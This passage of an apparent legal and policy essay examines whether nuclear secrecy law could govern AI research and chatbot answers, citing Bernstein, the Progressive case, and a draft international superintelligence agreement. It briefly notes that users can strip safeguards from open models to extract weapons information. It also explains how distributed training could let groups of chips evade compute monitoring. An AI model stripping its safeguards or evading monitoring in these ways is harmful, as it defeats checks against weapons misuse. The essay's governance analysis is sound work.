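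The Bernstein case is weak support for this distinction. Mark writes that the appeal judges denied protection to object code, but their opinion expressly left that question open. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. Scientists also publish weights so that colleagues can study them, which is similar to what Bernstein wanted to do. If Mark is right, the government would be freer to control files than ideas, but a scheme for classifying research needs to control ideas.

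A ban on publishing research would be a traditional prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of near-certain, immediate harm. With nuclear research, it could at least point to what bombs had done. Even so, Jacobs (2010) writes that the government would carry a "heavy burden" in court, even for nuclear data that the law treats as classified from birth. Mark found no comparable demonstration of harm for AI by September 2025, and no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even the risk of human extinction. Mark therefore advises against blanket bans on research.

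Courts might apply an easier test to a licence requirement for releasing models. If judges saw the rules as limiting what a model can do rather than the ideas it expresses, the government would only have to show that the rules substantially served an important interest. Mark would still include the safeguards that courts expect when speech needs a permit: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. Encode reports an objection from Adam Thierer, who suggests that government oversight of model releases could itself be an unlawful prior restraint.

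Officials can also ask publishers to withhold information voluntarily. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove key details from two papers on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* concludes that the request was lawful but that censoring the journals by force of law would usually be unconstitutional. The board changed its mind the next year, and both journals published the papers in full.

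### "All data concerning" what?

Two of the three subjects in the definition of Restricted Data depend on special nuclear material. An AI law might refer to "all data concerning the training of advanced AI models", but that would cover a statistics textbook, a repair manual for a data centre's cooling system, and an engineer's note that a model learns faster if its data is shuffled first. Replacing "advanced" with a number of operations wouldn't help much, because a threshold of 10²⁶ can classify a training run but not a training method. A method has no fixed number of operations, and researchers usually try it on a small model before they use it on a large one.

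Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a draft definition and cite Restricted Data as a precedent for it. They would restrict:

- training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose models towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing needed
- methods that would let developers train such systems outside monitored data centres
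- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international office would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017. Their paper was mostly about translating English into German and French, so an official who read it that year could reasonably have classed it as work on a specific application and allowed it. Scher and colleagues, writing with hindsight, cite the transformer as an example of how quickly one idea can advance AI. Their limits on training would not have applied to it either, because the largest model in the paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, less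 than a four-hundredth of the 10²² at which the agreement would begin monitoring.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, is easier to classify. It lets separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging about 500 times less data than usual, so the groups can be far apart. The agreement would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100 chips because one would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training becomes illegal. A hundred of these clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would need about a week. Methods like DiLoCo could make this possible. But its developers tested it only on models with up to 400 million parameters, so an official would still have to judge whether it works at a dangerous scale.

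The draft is clearer about DiLoCo than about the transformer because the part that covers DiLoCo refers to chips and buildings, which inspectors can count. Applying the draft to the transformer requires predicting what an idea will lead to. This supports the materials thesis, since even a rule about information is easier to apply when it refers to a physical thing.

Scher and colleagues' proposal improves on the Atomic Energy Act in one respect, because researchers could ask the international office whether their work is restricted, and the office could revise the categories. But every member government would have a representative in the office and would have to share reports of accidental discoveries with it. If someone accidentally discovered a much cheaper way to train a model, the report would go to an office that includes both Americans and Chinese. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that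 their proposed checks could leak sensitive information, but here disclosure would be part of the normal procedure.

The agreement would also require governments to ban teaching or publishing prohibited research. In the United States, this ban would face the same First Amendment objection as an ordinary statute, because the Supreme Court has held that a treaty can't override constitutional rights. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which works from the same agreement, takes no position on which research should be restricted. That is reasonable for a paper about verification methods, but an inspector who interviews a researcher needs to know which answers would reveal a violation.

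### An earlier attempt with cryptography

Cryptography may be a better precedent than nuclear physics because, like AI, it is mathematics that people can use without any rare material. When academics began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, considered seeking powers over their work like those DOE had over atomic research. A 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations covered public cryptography along with Restricted Data and secret patents.

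Congress never gave the agency that power. Researchers could instead submit papers voluntarily before publication, and the ideas spread. Officials had more success controlling products, since a company that sells software abroad has to deal with customs law, while a mathematician can simply publish a new proof in a journal. Scher and colleagues point out that the government used military export rules until 1996 to hold back the private sector's use of encryption.

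### The case for classifying AI research

Defenders of research controls can answer that delay is useful and that relatively few people are critical to the research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and cite a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. They argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending the funding and publication of dangerous work would slow it considerably.

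American AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons. A secrecy law might therefore change less at those companies than its critics fear, and the government could bind them to secrecy by contract, as the AEC did with the reactor companies in the 1950s. The supporters' best argument is that caps on chips and training become less effective over time unless the research that undermines them stops too.

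But the AEC dealt with people who needed its uranium or its permission. AI researchers can leave a company, move abroad or work on rented chips. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of their methods. If only the United States classified AI research, it would mainly keep American methods from American academics, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want China in the agreement from the start.

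Congress partly reversed its nuclear secrecy rules in 1954 because companies couldn't build reactors without the secret data. The National Interest (2025) draws on that change to recommend clear, centralised rules for AI that encourage commercial development.

### When a chatbot's answer is Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, can use the existing definition because their argument concerns nuclear weapons. If a model tells a user how to build a bomb, its answer is data concerning the design of atomic weapons. This holds even if the model was trained only on public sources, because the government argued successfully in the *Progressive* case that a combination of public facts could be secret. They conclude that there is a "high chance" of liability, and add that DOE or the NRC could use a subpoena to examine a suspect model's answers.

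That estimate seems too high. The 1979 ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* also says that an advanced model might infer Restricted Data from public information. It describes how DOE could build a licensing system on this possibility through a regulation that treats any model failing certain safety criteria as likely to produce such data. But it rates this use of the Act as "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation, because of the First Amendment and the difficulty of proving intent.

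Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets through the filter would be Restricted Data. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards. If they can then retrieve weapons information from the model, its weights, or the part of them that holds this information, might have been secret since training.

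If a model has memorised a leaked design and will reproduce it on request, its weights contain the design in much the same sense as a compressed file would. If a model can instead work the design out from textbook physics, the design may not exist anywhere until somebody asks for it. The born-secret doctrine applies from the moment data come into being, which suggests that the second model's weights aren't Restricted Data. But the AEC once claimed that the doctrine covered ideas in a private citizen's mind, and a government lawyer could make the same claim about weights. Separating out the secret part would also be hard, because a model usually spreads what it has learned over many weights.

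### Who has disclosed the secret?

Suppose three public papers each contain one harmless fact, and a model combines them into a weapon secret for a user who asked an innocent question. Nobody involved had the secret before the model produced it. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data, which doesn't cover a model because it isn't a person.

When a closed model's answer contains secret data, the company is the most plausible defendant because its servers sent the answer, even though no employee knew what was in it. If an open model runs on the user's own computer, the developer sent only the model file, perhaps a year earlier. The user has then produced the data alone, like a student working from library books, and discloses it only by passing it on. The developer of an open model may therefore face less legal risk from individual answers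 than the developer of a closed one, but it could be liable for releasing the model if a court decides that the weights already contained the secret.

Prosecutors would also have to prove intent or "reason to believe" under the Act. Zhang and Henderson think this may be easier than it sounds. In their reading, Judge Warren more or less assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" once he had found the article dangerous. AI companies have also warned the public about such dangers. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

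Using those warnings as evidence would be perverse, because companies would learn to stop giving them. A general warning about future models also falls far short of reason to believe that a particular answer will help an enemy. DOE had told the editors of *The Progressive* that specific passages were secret, but most developers have had no such notice. The Institute for Law & AI considers "reason to believe" hard to establish before any harm has happened. If DOE told a developer that a particular model revealed weapon secrets and the company released it anyway, the government's case would be much stronger.

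### Checking without the answers

A careful developer would want to test a model before release, but it doesn't have the correct answers to check the model's output against. If a model confidently picks one bomb design out of the many that the open literature suggests, a developer without clearance can't tell whether it is the right one, just as the physicists who read Morland's draft couldn't. If the developer asks the government, the response could confirm the guess, and the developer's record of the test might itself be Restricted Data.

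The NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, does know the answers. Its specialists have tested some of Anthropic's models in a classified setting, and in 2025 they helped the company develop a filter meant to separate worrying nuclear questions from ordinary ones. The agency can describe warning signs without explaining the physics behind them, so the company doesn't have to learn any secrets. It is hard to decide how much to describe, because a very detailed list would hint at which facts matter, while a vague one would block students who need help with reactor physics.

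This arrangement suits a large company that runs its own servers. Zhang and Henderson accept that "backchannel conversations" may be enough for a few big developers, but they want the government to publish thresholds and a procedure that smaller developers can use. Scientists had a similar problem under the 1946 Act, when they often couldn't tell what they were allowed to publish. Zhang and Henderson consider the issue most urgent for open models, and they also worry about AI systems that could do research and reconstruct secrets on their own.

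A recent law may limit how much of this testing the NNSA takes on. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* lets the agency spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions, which presumably include checking models for bomb designs. The agency can also support national security AI programmes run by bodies outside DOE, but only if those bodies pay the full cost and the work doesn't interfere with its nuclear mission. The NNSA is therefore unlikely to become a general testing service for AI models.

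States may have little room to fill the gap. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might override the nuclear part of any such state law, because Congress may have given the federal government sole control of the subject.

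### Is it worth restricting what models say?

A rule about how chatbots answer nuclear questions is much easier to defend than a rule about AI research. The subject is narrow, and officials already know which facts they want to protect. A chatbot can also give the same expert help to thousands of people at once, which no magazine article or retired physicist can do. A filter would burden the developer of a closed model little by comparison, and most users would never notice it.

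The rule might also achieve less than it seems to. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. By his own account, he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson quote him and conclude by questioning whether restricting information is the right approach if an ordinary person with a chatbot can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments might do better to intervene at a later stage. For nuclear weapons, that means guarding the plutonium and enriched uranium. A person who reads a secret paper on training AI needs only chips to use it, and chips can be bought or rented.

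### Control by request

In 2026 the White House used neither approach when it asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, an AI model that officials feared would help hackers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the government had no specific power to block a release and no fixed thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but refusing risked worsening its already poor relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

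thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, describes the same request as an order and says the White House was seriously considering a requirement that developers get permission before releasing any highly capable model. The essay allows that this could be the right policy if officials carried it out well, but criticises the administration for having avoided the groundwork.

The AEC made a similar request in the 1960s, when it asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge research and they agreed. Both requests avoided a dispute over definitions because the government was dealing with a few companies that had reasons to stay on good terms with it. A smaller developer can't look up what the White House asked of Anthropic and work out whether its own model would qualify. If a developer has already published its weights, a White House request would no longer be useful.
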